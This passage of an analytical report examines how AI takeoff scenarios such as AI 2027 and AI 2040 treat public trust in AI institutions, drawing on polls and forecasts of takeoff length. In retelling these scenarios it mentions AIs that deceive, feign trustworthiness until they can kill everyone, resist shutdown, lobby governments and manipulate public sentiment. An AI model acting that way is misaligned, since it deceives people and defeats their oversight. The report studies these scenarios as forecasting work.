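# How to model public trust in AI institutions in takeoff scenarios

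## What takeoff scenarios are and how they have treated the public

A takeoff scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence (AI) might go from roughly human-level ability to far above it. Forecasters call this transition, the takeoff, fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years. Some authors offer their scenario as a forecast, some as one possible path, and some as a plan they would like governments to follow. The scenarios tend to focus on computing power, the speed of AI research and rivalry between the United States and China, but they also include members of the public, who lose jobs, march in Washington, answer pollsters and vote. An author who includes the public has to decide, deliberately or not, whether events should change people's trust in the organisations that build and govern AI, and whether that trust should affect later events.

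The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing sessions that act out a crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December. This nine-month takeoff is fast, though the writers think events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median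 estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Although the details of a takeoff scenario will surely be wrong, the AI Futures Project argues that writing one is useful because a concrete story exposes questions that an abstract one hides, and because dated claims let people check later who was right. Other authors write scenarios to test policy. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios so that policymakers can try a proposal against several futures and keep the parts that hold up. Kokotajlo has discussed a related practice with the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare called "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working through a scenario in which it operates.

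A policy test is only as good as the reactions the author has built in, so it matters whether a quantity is a fixed input or a responsive variable. A fixed input is set in advance and nothing in the story changes it, like the date of the 2028 US presidential election. A responsive variable (economists say "endogenous") changes with events and then changes later events, so it needs links in both directions. OpenBrain's research speed is responsive because better models speed up research, and faster research brings better models sooner.

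A scenario can treat the public in four ways. It can leave the public out. It can include the public as scenery, so that people protest or grumble and nothing follows. It can treat public opinion as a fixed constraint, which limits what companies and governments can do but doesn't change in response to events. Or it can treat opinion as a responsive variable, which changes in response to events and affects later ones. A quick way to tell these treatments apart is to delete every sentence about the public and check whether any later events have lost their cause.

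### Trust, legitimacy and salience

AI institutions are the companies that build advanced AI, the government bodies that regulate or use it, and the independent bodies that test it. This report separates trust, legitimacy and salience because "public opinion" is too loose a term. Trust is willingness to depend on an AI institution without being able to check or control what it does. Legitimacy is public acceptance that an institution has the right to make its decisions, even unwelcome ones. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country.

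Suppose 60% of Americans distrust an AI company, but only 1% would name AI when asked for the country's biggest problem. Most of the 60% also accept that a private firm may decide which products to launch. Trust in the company is low, but its legitimacy is intact and the issue has very low salience. A senator who went after the company would slightly please many voters but win very few votes. If the issue became salient, the same level of distrust could become a political force.

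The example is plausible. McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Coming AI Backlash*, described AI in mid-2026 as deeply unpopular yet missing from Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to Americans. In polling from the same year, covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. AI's absence from Gallup's list therefore doesn't mean that hardly any voters cared, since an issue can rank high when people compare it with others and still be the top problem for almost nobody.

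### Public opinion in AI 2027 before the leak

In most of *AI 2027*, the public dislikes AI, but this has little effect on events. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases a cheap model, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Nothing comes of the protest, and the Department of Defense then quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain.

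In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and puts a model named Agent-3-mini on sale. The scenario's only full poll result in the run-up to the crisis comes at this point: 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. Net approval (approval minus disapproval) is −35. AI 2027 attributes this to a belief that AI is a Big Tech plot to steal jobs. It says the public "still" thinks so, which suggests a standing attitude more than a reaction to the launch. In the same month, one American in ten, mostly young people, considers an AI a close friend. People in the scenario can be fond of the product while disliking its maker, so a modeller should not infer trust in AI institutions from the popularity of AI systems.

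By August the company's net favourability is sliding towards −40, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland. White House officials know how unpopular AI is. They offer job training and unemployment insurance, point to a booming stock market, and then focus entirely on beating China. The public is now a constraint, but the government spends a modest sum to contain discontent and continues the race as before.

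Whether that is plausible depends on two openly stated assumptions. The first is that the public will not know what is going on, and so cannot react to it. In its list of takeaways, the AI Futures Project argues that people outside the companies are already months behind the best internal systems, and that a few months will mean an enormous gap once AI is doing the research. The second concerns how public opinion becomes law. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too far out of the loop, and too divided or deferential to the President. Someone who rejects either assumption should expect a company's net approval of −35 to lead to more than a retraining programme.

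The story includes public opinion, but the numerical forecast behind its timetable does not. The forecast dates each milestone between automated coding and superintelligence by estimating how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software, then adjusting for how much AI speeds up the work. Neither the estimate nor the adjustment has a term for regulation, protest or a government that becomes too worried to continue.

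### October 2027

The treatment of the public changes when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. The memo makes the case that Agent-4, OpenBrain's secret newest model, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The public learns of Agent-4 and its dangers from the same article and responds with a massive backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Twenty per cent of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Unemployment, however, has risen by only one point in a year and is well within its historic range, even though AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024.

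Events clearly affect public opinion in this scenario. The change reported for October is in salience, and there is no new approval rating for that month. OpenBrain's approval was already at −35 in July, and the government disregarded it. By October, people also have a specific cause for alarm and rank it above their other worries.

The public's effect on events is harder to determine. After the leak, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage the company jointly. But *AI 2027* also says that officials were getting nervous before the memo and the backlash, and that they feared the company's growing power. It lists misalignment, concentration of power and "normal concerns like job loss" as the motives for tighter control. Without the public backlash, the committee might still have been formed,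 perhaps a month or two later. *AI 2027* doesn't show how much public anger contributed to the decision.

### The two endings

The story then splits. In both endings the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 on whether to go on using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Company leaders persuade themselves that a few quick fixes have dealt with the danger, and the account no longer mentions the backlash. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. The AI Futures Project attributes this vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment.

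The two branches split at the vote, so everything the public knows and feels up to that point is the same in both. Yet the scenario includes the outgoing link in one branch and omits it from the other, and no difference in opinion explains why. Chance could explain the different endings, since a 6–4 vote is close and public pressure might make a slowdown more likely without guaranteeing it. But then the race ending should also include that pressure, as something the committee overrode, and overriding it should have consequences for someone. In the race ending, it has none.

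Public support for a treaty also affects the outcome in only one of the two endings. In the race ending, China is frightened of falling behind and offers large concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and, as the AI Futures Project puts it, "The race continues." In the slowdown ending, the two countries agree a treaty in July 2028, partly because the public supports a deal. Other reasons include unease about the pace of change and the AIs' case that each side could verify the other's compliance. The circumstances differ between the endings, so this contrast is less clean than the one over the vote.

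The team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely have left humans in control. Public opinion therefore changes nothing important in their best-guess ending, but it becomes influential in the one they wrote to reach a better outcome.

The timing of the presidential election may explain part of the difference. In the race ending, humans' last chance to keep control of their future probably comes in December 2027, eleven months before the election, so the vote comes too late. The slowdown ending lasts long enough to include a campaign. By March 2028 most people want AI to stop, so the Vice President runs on having prevented dangerous superintelligence instead of on the administration's record of pushing AI forward, and every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leadership. The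 Vice President trails badly that month. Over the summer the administration releases more information, the arms build-up slows and the treaty arrives, and by September the Vice President leads by five points. Events change public opinion, which changes what politicians promise but not always what they do. In February 2028, with populists demanding stricter controls, the President still chooses to race China for outright victory.

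Even in this branch, AI 2027 treats its approval numbers loosely. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 in March 2028, 15 to 20 points better than in the previous summer, although the mood turns "increasingly anti-AI" over those months and people see job losses accelerating. Perhaps government control of the company or the shutdown of Agent-4 reassured some people. AI 2027 does not explain the improvement, and a written rule for how trust changes would have required an explanation.

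Legitimacy, the question of who has the right to decide, becomes an issue only once, late in the slowdown ending, when trust is recovering and the treaty is popular. At town halls in September 2028, people ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President's opponent argues that Congress should control them, not an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this.

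In both endings, AI itself influences public trust, which ordinary political models leave out. In May 2028 of the slowdown ending, a superhuman model is released to the public with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. In the race ending, no such campaign is necessary at first. The predicted disasters don't happen, people dismiss those who warned of them, and by 2029 confidence grows with each week that passes without treachery. The public is responding sensibly to the evidence it can see, but its trust is misplaced because the AIs are waiting until they are strong enough to kill everyone.

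### Other scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations bases its five scenarios on two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control it. Public opinion is not a variable, but one of the key takeaways is that many people underestimate how much society may resist the changes AI brings. The scenarios differ considerably in how much of this resistance they depict.

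In the scenario "Big AI", AI systems become indispensable by 2026 and public scepticism fades. In 2027, crises over deepfakes (fabricated but convincing video or audio) push the United States towards restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. The summary does not mention public anger as a step between the crises and the restrictions.

The public features much more in "Plateau", at least in its darker ending. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model. Uncensored copies spread, and automated hacking overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Trust in digital news erodes. Anger then spreads to the whole AI sector, because few people distinguish companies that release open models from those that do not. There are protests in major capitals. In the first half of 2028 the United States, the European Union and China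 hastily pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Civil society groups had asked for regulation before the safeguards were broken, but governments had declined.

That is a trust shock, a sudden change in trust after a particular event, followed within months by a binding rule, so trust here is close to a responsive variable. The example has the same weakness as October 2027 in *AI 2027*, because governments might have acted even without protests. The attacks also did billions in damage and soured relations between the great powers. In "Plateau", AI also never reaches general intelligence, so governments have more time than they would in a fast takeoff. The agreement between the two projects is not independent evidence either, since the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI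 2027*.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (Veld, 2026), from early that year, reworks *AI 2027* with two stated changes, neither of which concerns the public. OpenBrain now has two rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 responds differently when the company tries to shut it down.

The major scenario of 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July with the subtitle "Plan A", which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, suggests that readers compare politicians' proposals with it. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, readers can ask whether that politician has an equally good outcome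 in mind. For this purpose, *AI 2040* can assume that governments find the will to act, which makes political will a fixed input set to a favourable value.

The story does include public pressure, with both 2028 presidential candidates facing constant questions about AI and trying out "increasingly dramatic ideas" on the campaign trail. A reader who quoted that line in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the project had not followed it through. If AI really is the most salient issue of the election, the reader argued, candidates will try to outbid each other, and the simplest proposal, a government takeover of the AI companies, will win. The reader found no such takeover among the options in the plan. The objection is a good one, because strong public feeling might produce a policy, but there is no particular reason to expect the careful one that the project prefers.

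| Scenario | What moves opinion | What opinion moves | Treatment of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, late 2026 | Fear of job loss | Nothing | Scenery |
| *AI 2027*, July to August 2027 | Little; a standing dislike | Job training and unemployment insurance | Fixed constraint, cheaply met |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | The leaked memo | Subpoenas; perhaps the Oversight Committee | Responsive, with a doubtful outgoing link |
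| *AI 2027*, race ending | Absence of visible disasters | No major decision | Scenery |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Job losses, new information, the treaty | The vote, the campaign, the treaty | Responsive, though not consistently |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Big AI" | Everyday usefulness of AI | Nothing stated | Scenery |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau", darker ending | A wave of cyberattacks | Perhaps the laws on open models | Close to responsive |
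| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Not specified in the plan's premise | Candidates' proposals | Political will as a fixed input |

Kokotajlo has a view on how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, and he told Lawfare what had already led him to revise it. The scenario does not include that estimate. If it modeled trust as a variable that responds to events, it would include part of the estimate, and a forecaster could see which events raise or lower the odds of a deal.

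## Deciding whether trust needs to be a variable

A takeoff scenario can leave out public trust, hold it constant, or let events change it. Letting it change takes the most work, because the forecaster has to estimate both what changes trust and how trust affects governments and companies. Both estimates will be rough, so the work is worth doing only if it could change how the scenario turns out.

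### Leaving trust out

The AI Futures Project now deliberately excludes government slowdowns, and with them most of the public's influence, from its timeline forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Their supplementary materials had once implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the team had given the matter little thought, and some members were leaving slowdowns out. They decided that a forecast with a clear condition is more informative than one that tries to account for every possible degree of slowdown.

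Leaving out the slowdown is sensible for a table of dates. A government can use the table to see roughly how long it has if it does nothing, and the omission doesn't imply that the public is powerless. But anyone who wants to know what will happen has to add the slowdown back in. Leaving it out is also awkward in a scenario, which usually includes a president, Congress and the news media, because the writer has to make them do something.

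The main reason to think the public won't matter is speed. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander worries that the world could go from basically normal to controlled by a superintelligence in a year or two, and thinks even a nimble, competent government would have trouble responding. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland describes how people might lose control. Once AIs are obviously better at strategy than people, company leaders let them make nearly all the strategic decisions, perhaps within months. Senior officials adopt the same systems because colleagues who use them get more done, and the AIs also help lobby the government. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose their last chance to keep control by the end of 2027, so a protest movement in 2029 would be too late.

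This argument is strong if takeoff lasts months and gets weaker with each extra year. It also leaves out anything the public does before takeoff. For example, a law Congress passes because of chatbots or electricity bills is already in force when it begins.

Another argument for leaving trust out is that public opinion has only a weak effect on policy. Even *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that public opinion usually can't create much change by itself. The post describes it as most effective as a brake, citing Donald Trump's failed attempt to repeal Obamacare in his first term. This limitation matters less in a takeoff, where many of the outcomes at stake are delays and pauses. But the Obamacare backlash stopped the government from acting, whereas stopping a private company's training run requires the government to act. Public opposition should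 therefore be better at stopping data centres that need permits, or bills that would shield companies from state law, than research inside a laboratory.

Adding a trust variable also risks false precision, because nobody has measured how a takeoff would change trust, and an equation can make a guess look like a finding. The AI Futures Project has faced this complaint about its forecasts of AI capability. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that only some of their parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, but they argue that a model makes explicit the weighing that forecasters otherwise do in their heads. The same argument applies to trust, because a forecaster who leaves it out is assuming that it has no effect. But the choice of model can also change a forecast substantially. Improvements to their model moved their median date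 for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and changed their views more than new evidence did. A poorly chosen trust equation could distort a forecast to a similar degree, so a forecaster who adds one should also report the result without it.

### Treating trust as a fixed input

A forecaster might accept that public opinion matters but doubt that it will change much. McGuire reports that 46% of voters already have negative feelings about AI and 26% have positive ones, and that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned. Bad news can turn fewer people against AI when so many already dislike it, and politicians may already be taking that hostility into account. *AI 2027* treats the public roughly this way in the summer before its crisis. The record so far gives this view some support. Lifland and colleagues call public salience their scenario's biggest predictive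 error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase.

People may also interpret new events through beliefs they already hold. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that politicians' ability to exploit AI for partisan gain depends on whom the public thinks AI helps and harms. Many respondents already saw AI as a threat. They might see a round of layoffs as confirming that view and vote as they did before.

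However, the argument from saturation is weaker than the polls suggest. In McGuire's figures, 28% of voters are neither positive nor negative, which is more than enough to decide an election. A takeoff would also change who wins and who loses from AI, which would give people reason to revise their beliefs about both. Even if approval doesn't change, salience can rise. A forecaster who thinks approval barely moves in the polls could hold it fixed and let only salience vary, which is simpler than modelling both.

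### Making trust responsive

The first reason to let trust respond to events is consistency. AI progress causes both job losses and accidents, so an author who includes them but holds opinion fixed implausibly assumes that people wouldn't react. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended path, is an extreme example. Even with its slowdown, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s while economic growth roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Each citizen also receives a dividend, which *Introducing Plan A* puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The public might be furious about the jobs or delighted with the money, but people are unlikely to feel the same as they did in 2026.

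McGuire makes the boldest prediction of this kind, that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election. McGuire argues that AI capability has been doubling about every four months since 2024, and that at this rate the best models at the election will be 250 times more capable than those of mid-2026. Voters would then experience job losses and misuse personally, and their pressure would end the near-absence of federal regulation. Signs of demand for regulation already include more than 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025 and a call from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on building data centres.

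McGuire's forecast has a date and will be easy to check, but its intermediate steps are imprecise. A 250-fold gain in capability doesn't correspond to any particular number of lost jobs, and McGuire doesn't estimate how many lost jobs would make AI voters' top concern. McGuire's claim about delay is more useful to a modeller. McGuire expects that the longer Washington puts off serious policy, the more pressure builds and the more likely a hasty reaction to a crisis becomes. Such a reaction might protect nobody and still damage American competitiveness. If so, trust affects the quality of regulation as well as its timing, and a model that holds trust fixed would miss both effects.

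Other writers expect the same general response. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) notes that demands for government intervention have grown in the past as emerging technologies raised public alarm. A *Financial Times* column, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026), compares the public to people in a speeding car with no seat belt and no hands on the wheel, who will naturally vote to brake. The column adds that whether change feels too fast depends on how well society can cope, which safety nets and training can improve. The same job losses might therefore provoke a much stronger reaction in one country than in another.

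Alexander gives regulation a large role for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. He calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a long gap and attributes to it much of the probability beyond three years and almost all of it beyond ten. He also thinks its effect is limited, because regulation has delayed Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years, and because AI that succeeds in jobs needing no government approval will win regulatory victories elsewhere.

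If regulation can slow the spread of AI by years, a forecaster has to say where the regulation comes from. Public distrust is one possible source, but existing licensing rules could cause a long delay without any change in opinion. Alexander's estimates for a pause depend more clearly on public feeling. He thinks that if the United States wanted a pause today and approached China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one. Yet he gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on such a pause before the point of no return, even after allowing for the possibility that the United States never wants one. His reasons for optimism are a catastrophe caused by AI, a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful too quickly, and a change of government. It would be hard to explain such a large rise in the odds if public opinion stayed at its present level.

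The best objection to a trust variable that responds to events is that events might change policy directly. After a serious AI accident, officials may act because they are frightened themselves, whether or not the public is angry. A model that attributes the whole policy response to public opinion would then exaggerate the effect of trust. Modelers can avoid this by including both a direct path from accident to policy and a path through public opinion, and by attributing to opinion only the additional response it explains.

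Public opposition can also constrain AI without frightening officials first. In Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), Morgan Stanley analysts describe public pushback as "emerging as a binding constraint" on AI, particularly on data centre construction, and the investment bank Jefferies says that setbacks to these projects are "sapping confidence" among investors. Residents can oppose a data centre without having suffered an AI accident or waiting for Congress to act.

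### A test for including it

These arguments differ mostly on how soon and how much trust affects outcomes, and a forecaster can check both for a given scenario. Trust needs to be a variable if a plausible change in it would alter a key outcome before the scenario's decisive date.

The key outcome might be whether a company deploys a dangerous model, or whether two governments sign a treaty. The decisive date is the last day people could change that outcome, and it often comes well before the dramatic event. Alexander's definition of the point of no return works well when the outcome is human survival. He defines it as the point when humans no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them, either because the AI could do so immediately or because it controls so much of the government and economy that people can't coordinate a change of course. If the outcome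 is how many jobs AI does in 2035, the decisive date is later and trust has more time to affect it.

The forecaster writes the key decision twice, once with trust at the lowest believable level and once at the highest. If the decision is the same both times, trust can stay out of the scenario. If it differs, the forecaster should ask whether events in the story would move trust that far before the decision is made. If not, trust can be a fixed input, as long as the forecaster states it. If so, trust should respond to events. Public pressure could easily change the result of a close committee vote, such as the 6–4 votes in *AI 2027*, but probably couldn't change a unanimous one.

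Trying two extremes requires a range and no equation, so the forecaster can find out whether trust matters before spending much effort on modelling it. The timing can be written as a simple inequality. Let *T* be the time from the start of takeoff to the decisive date. Let *V* be the time from the start of takeoff until the public can see AI's effects, and let *L* be the policy lag, the time from a change in opinion to a rule that constrains anyone. Public reaction to those effects can alter the outcome through regulation only if

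*V* + *L* < *T*.

Suppose the effects become visible after three months and a rule takes another twelve. The rule then arrives six months after a nine-month takeoff ends, but nine months before a two-year takeoff ends. *V* can also be negative, because people may lose jobs to AI, or fear that they will, before takeoff begins.

### How long takeoff might last

The length of takeoff often determines whether trust needs to be a variable. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider it at least as important to forecast as the arrival date of human-level AI, though it gets far less attention. The forecast behind *AI 2027* measured takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025)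 put the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder's assumed arrival in March 2027. The 80% interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

In December 2025 the team published a new model with a slower median takeoff. It gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. The change came mainly from a new estimate of how quickly AIs improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 30% less time than the one before, so progress kept accelerating. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. Growth in computing power offsets some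 of this slowdown.

The new model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland thought its takeoffs were somewhat too slow, because it leaves out AI's help with designing and producing hardware, and raised the estimate to 60%. The August 2026 update then lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now accounts for the time it takes to train an AI that uses the latest software improvements. Halstead noted that including the automation of hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

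| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2025, Lifland's adjusted view | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% under 1 year; 60% under 3 years |
| Lifland on AXRP, published August 2026 but recorded earlier | Automated coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years; 80% under about 10 years |
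| Alexander on Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year; 50% under 4 years; 75% under 10 years |

The rows use different starting and finishing points, so Alexander's four years and Lifland's two don't necessarily conflict. Alexander also assumes no international pause. Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the gap. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but that his median for the gap itself was about 1.25 years. Both dates have long tails, which stretch the distance between their medians.

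Since takeoff length is uncertain, the inequality gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Lifland's adjusted figures from December 2025 give a 70% chance that takeoff lasts more than one year and a 40% chance that it lasts more than three. A public response that takes fifteen months would therefore have between a 40% and a 70% chance of arriving before superintelligence. That is too high to leave trust out of a forecast that covers the whole range of takeoff lengths, but it is still reasonable to leave it out of a single scenario in which takeoff lasts six months and its effects stay hidden.

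It also matters whether superintelligence arrives before or after the election that McGuire has in mind. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that 75% of that pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. Adding the nine months that *AI 2027* allows between its superhuman coder and superintelligence would put superintelligence in early 2028, before the election. Adding Lifland's two years instead would put it in mid-2029, after a new president has taken office. In Lifland's own forecast, the election would probably come before takeoff starts, because his median for an automated coder was around 2032 when he spoke to AXRP.

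### Policy lag and visibility

A single figure for policy lag would mislead, because an executive order, a state law and a treaty take very different amounts of time. Local opposition to data centres can work faster than any of them. Forecasters should also apply the same assumptions to both sides of the inequality. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, argues that "enormous inertia" in institutions, infrastructure and politics slows a path like *AI 2027*. If political inertia lengthens takeoff, it probably lengthens the policy lag too, so the public may gain less time than it seems.

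Visibility is the hardest of the three to estimate because companies partly control it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that public evidence of powerful AI could come late if companies don't quickly release their strongest systems. McGuire reports that leading American laboratories are already holding back their most advanced models for fear of misuse. That may be prudent, but it means people will judge AI by weaker systems than the ones that matter most.

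The kind of effect also matters. *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, finds that talk of extinction has not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when the harm affects people's own lives, such as disruption to jobs. A forecaster should therefore allow more time for the public to react to an abstract danger than to layoffs.

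But layoffs may come late. Alexander's median gap between human-level and superhuman AI is four years, while his median for AI taking over half of knowledge work is ten, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Regulation that slows the spread of AI at work could lengthen the delay. It would protect jobs, but it would also postpone the evidence that would alarm voters while research inside the companies continues. Politicians would notice long before half of knowledge workers lost their jobs, though, so ten years is an upper limit on the delay, and the actual delay is probably much shorter.

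A disaster could make the danger visible overnight. Alexander puts a 50% chance on a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or COVID-19 in March 2020. An erratic AI in control of something important might cause one. But people may be slow to give AI control of important systems, and an AI clever enough to do serious harm may also be clever enough to wait. The odds are even and *V* could differ by years between the two cases, so a forecaster should write the scenario both with and without a warning shot.

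### Scenarios that predict and scenarios that test a policy

A predictive scenario needs a trust variable only if trust changes what is likely to happen. A policy scenario can need one even if it doesn't predict whether anyone will adopt the policy. Antoine Buteau, a blogger, calls the AI Futures Project's plan a "stress test" in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. A stress test should mainly check whether the policy would survive the public's reaction.

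*AI 2040* assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. The paper therefore examines closely whether China would sign and whether either side could cheat. It pays less attention to American voters, although the plan has to last through more than a decade of elections and the loss of most paid work. It is fair to assume that a government adopts the plan, but assuming that voters keep supporting it removes one of the ways it could fail.

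The plan also relies, less obviously, on public trust in AI advisers. Alexander asks what would give politicians the will to solve so many problems in the 2030s, and the team's answer is AI forecasters and advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult. The team hopes that trustworthy AIs could convince people that the recommended policies will go well. But people could ignore the AIs even when they are right, especially people who had just lost their jobs to similar systems. To test the plan properly, someone would have to rerun the 2030s part of the scenario with a public that doesn't believe the AIs.

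## Choosing what to measure and reading the polls

A forecaster who includes trust in a model needs a starting value, and no single poll supplies one. In early October 2026, 46% of American registered voters had a favourable view of AI, and two-thirds wanted more regulation of it. At the end of September, 24% of American adults had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Also in September, about 1% named technology as the country's most important problem. A modeller could label any of these figures "trust in AI", and the scenario's public would look divided, hostile or indifferent depending on which one they chose.

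### Opinions of AI and of the people in charge of it

Favourability is people's overall opinion of the technology. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in a survey of 1–5 October. A model needs favourability to estimate how readily people will adopt AI and how much they would mind losing it, but it is a poor guide to what they want from government. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of people in the same survey who love the technology wanted more regulation. Dislike doesn't always stop people using AI, since 35% of those with an unfavourable view still use it.

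Trust in company leaders is closer to trust in the strict sense. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a 13 November poll of Americans, asked about the leaders' character, whereas Quinnipiac asked about the respondent's own trust. Someone can think an executive is honest and still not want to rely on that person's unchecked promises, so the two questions belong in separate series.

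A model needs this quantity to predict whether the public will accept a company's assurances after a leak or an accident. Trust can still rise or fall among the 50% who answered "some" or "not so much", but it can't fall further among the 45% who have none at all.

Ratings of individual executives are harder to use, because most people have never heard of some of them. In October, Navigator Research put Elon Musk's net favourability at −20 and that of Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei at −6. Amodei's score was closer to zero because 83% of respondents didn't know who he was. Among people with an opinion, 39% liked Musk, 37% liked OpenAI's Sam Altman, 34% liked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and 33% liked Amodei. If a takeoff made Amodei famous and new opinions split as the existing ones do, his net score would fall to around −30 even if nobody changed their mind.

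Trust in government needs its own measure, and Americans have little trust in either party on AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Navigator's October survey let voters pick three from a list of possible regulators. Independent experts outside government and industry got 48%, a new federal agency 33%, and AI companies and an international body 21% each. Of these polls, Navigator's question comes closest to measuring legitimacy. A scenario that gives control of AI to a committee of company leaders and officials, as *AI 2027* does, should start that committee with little legitimacy.

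### Concern and support for regulation

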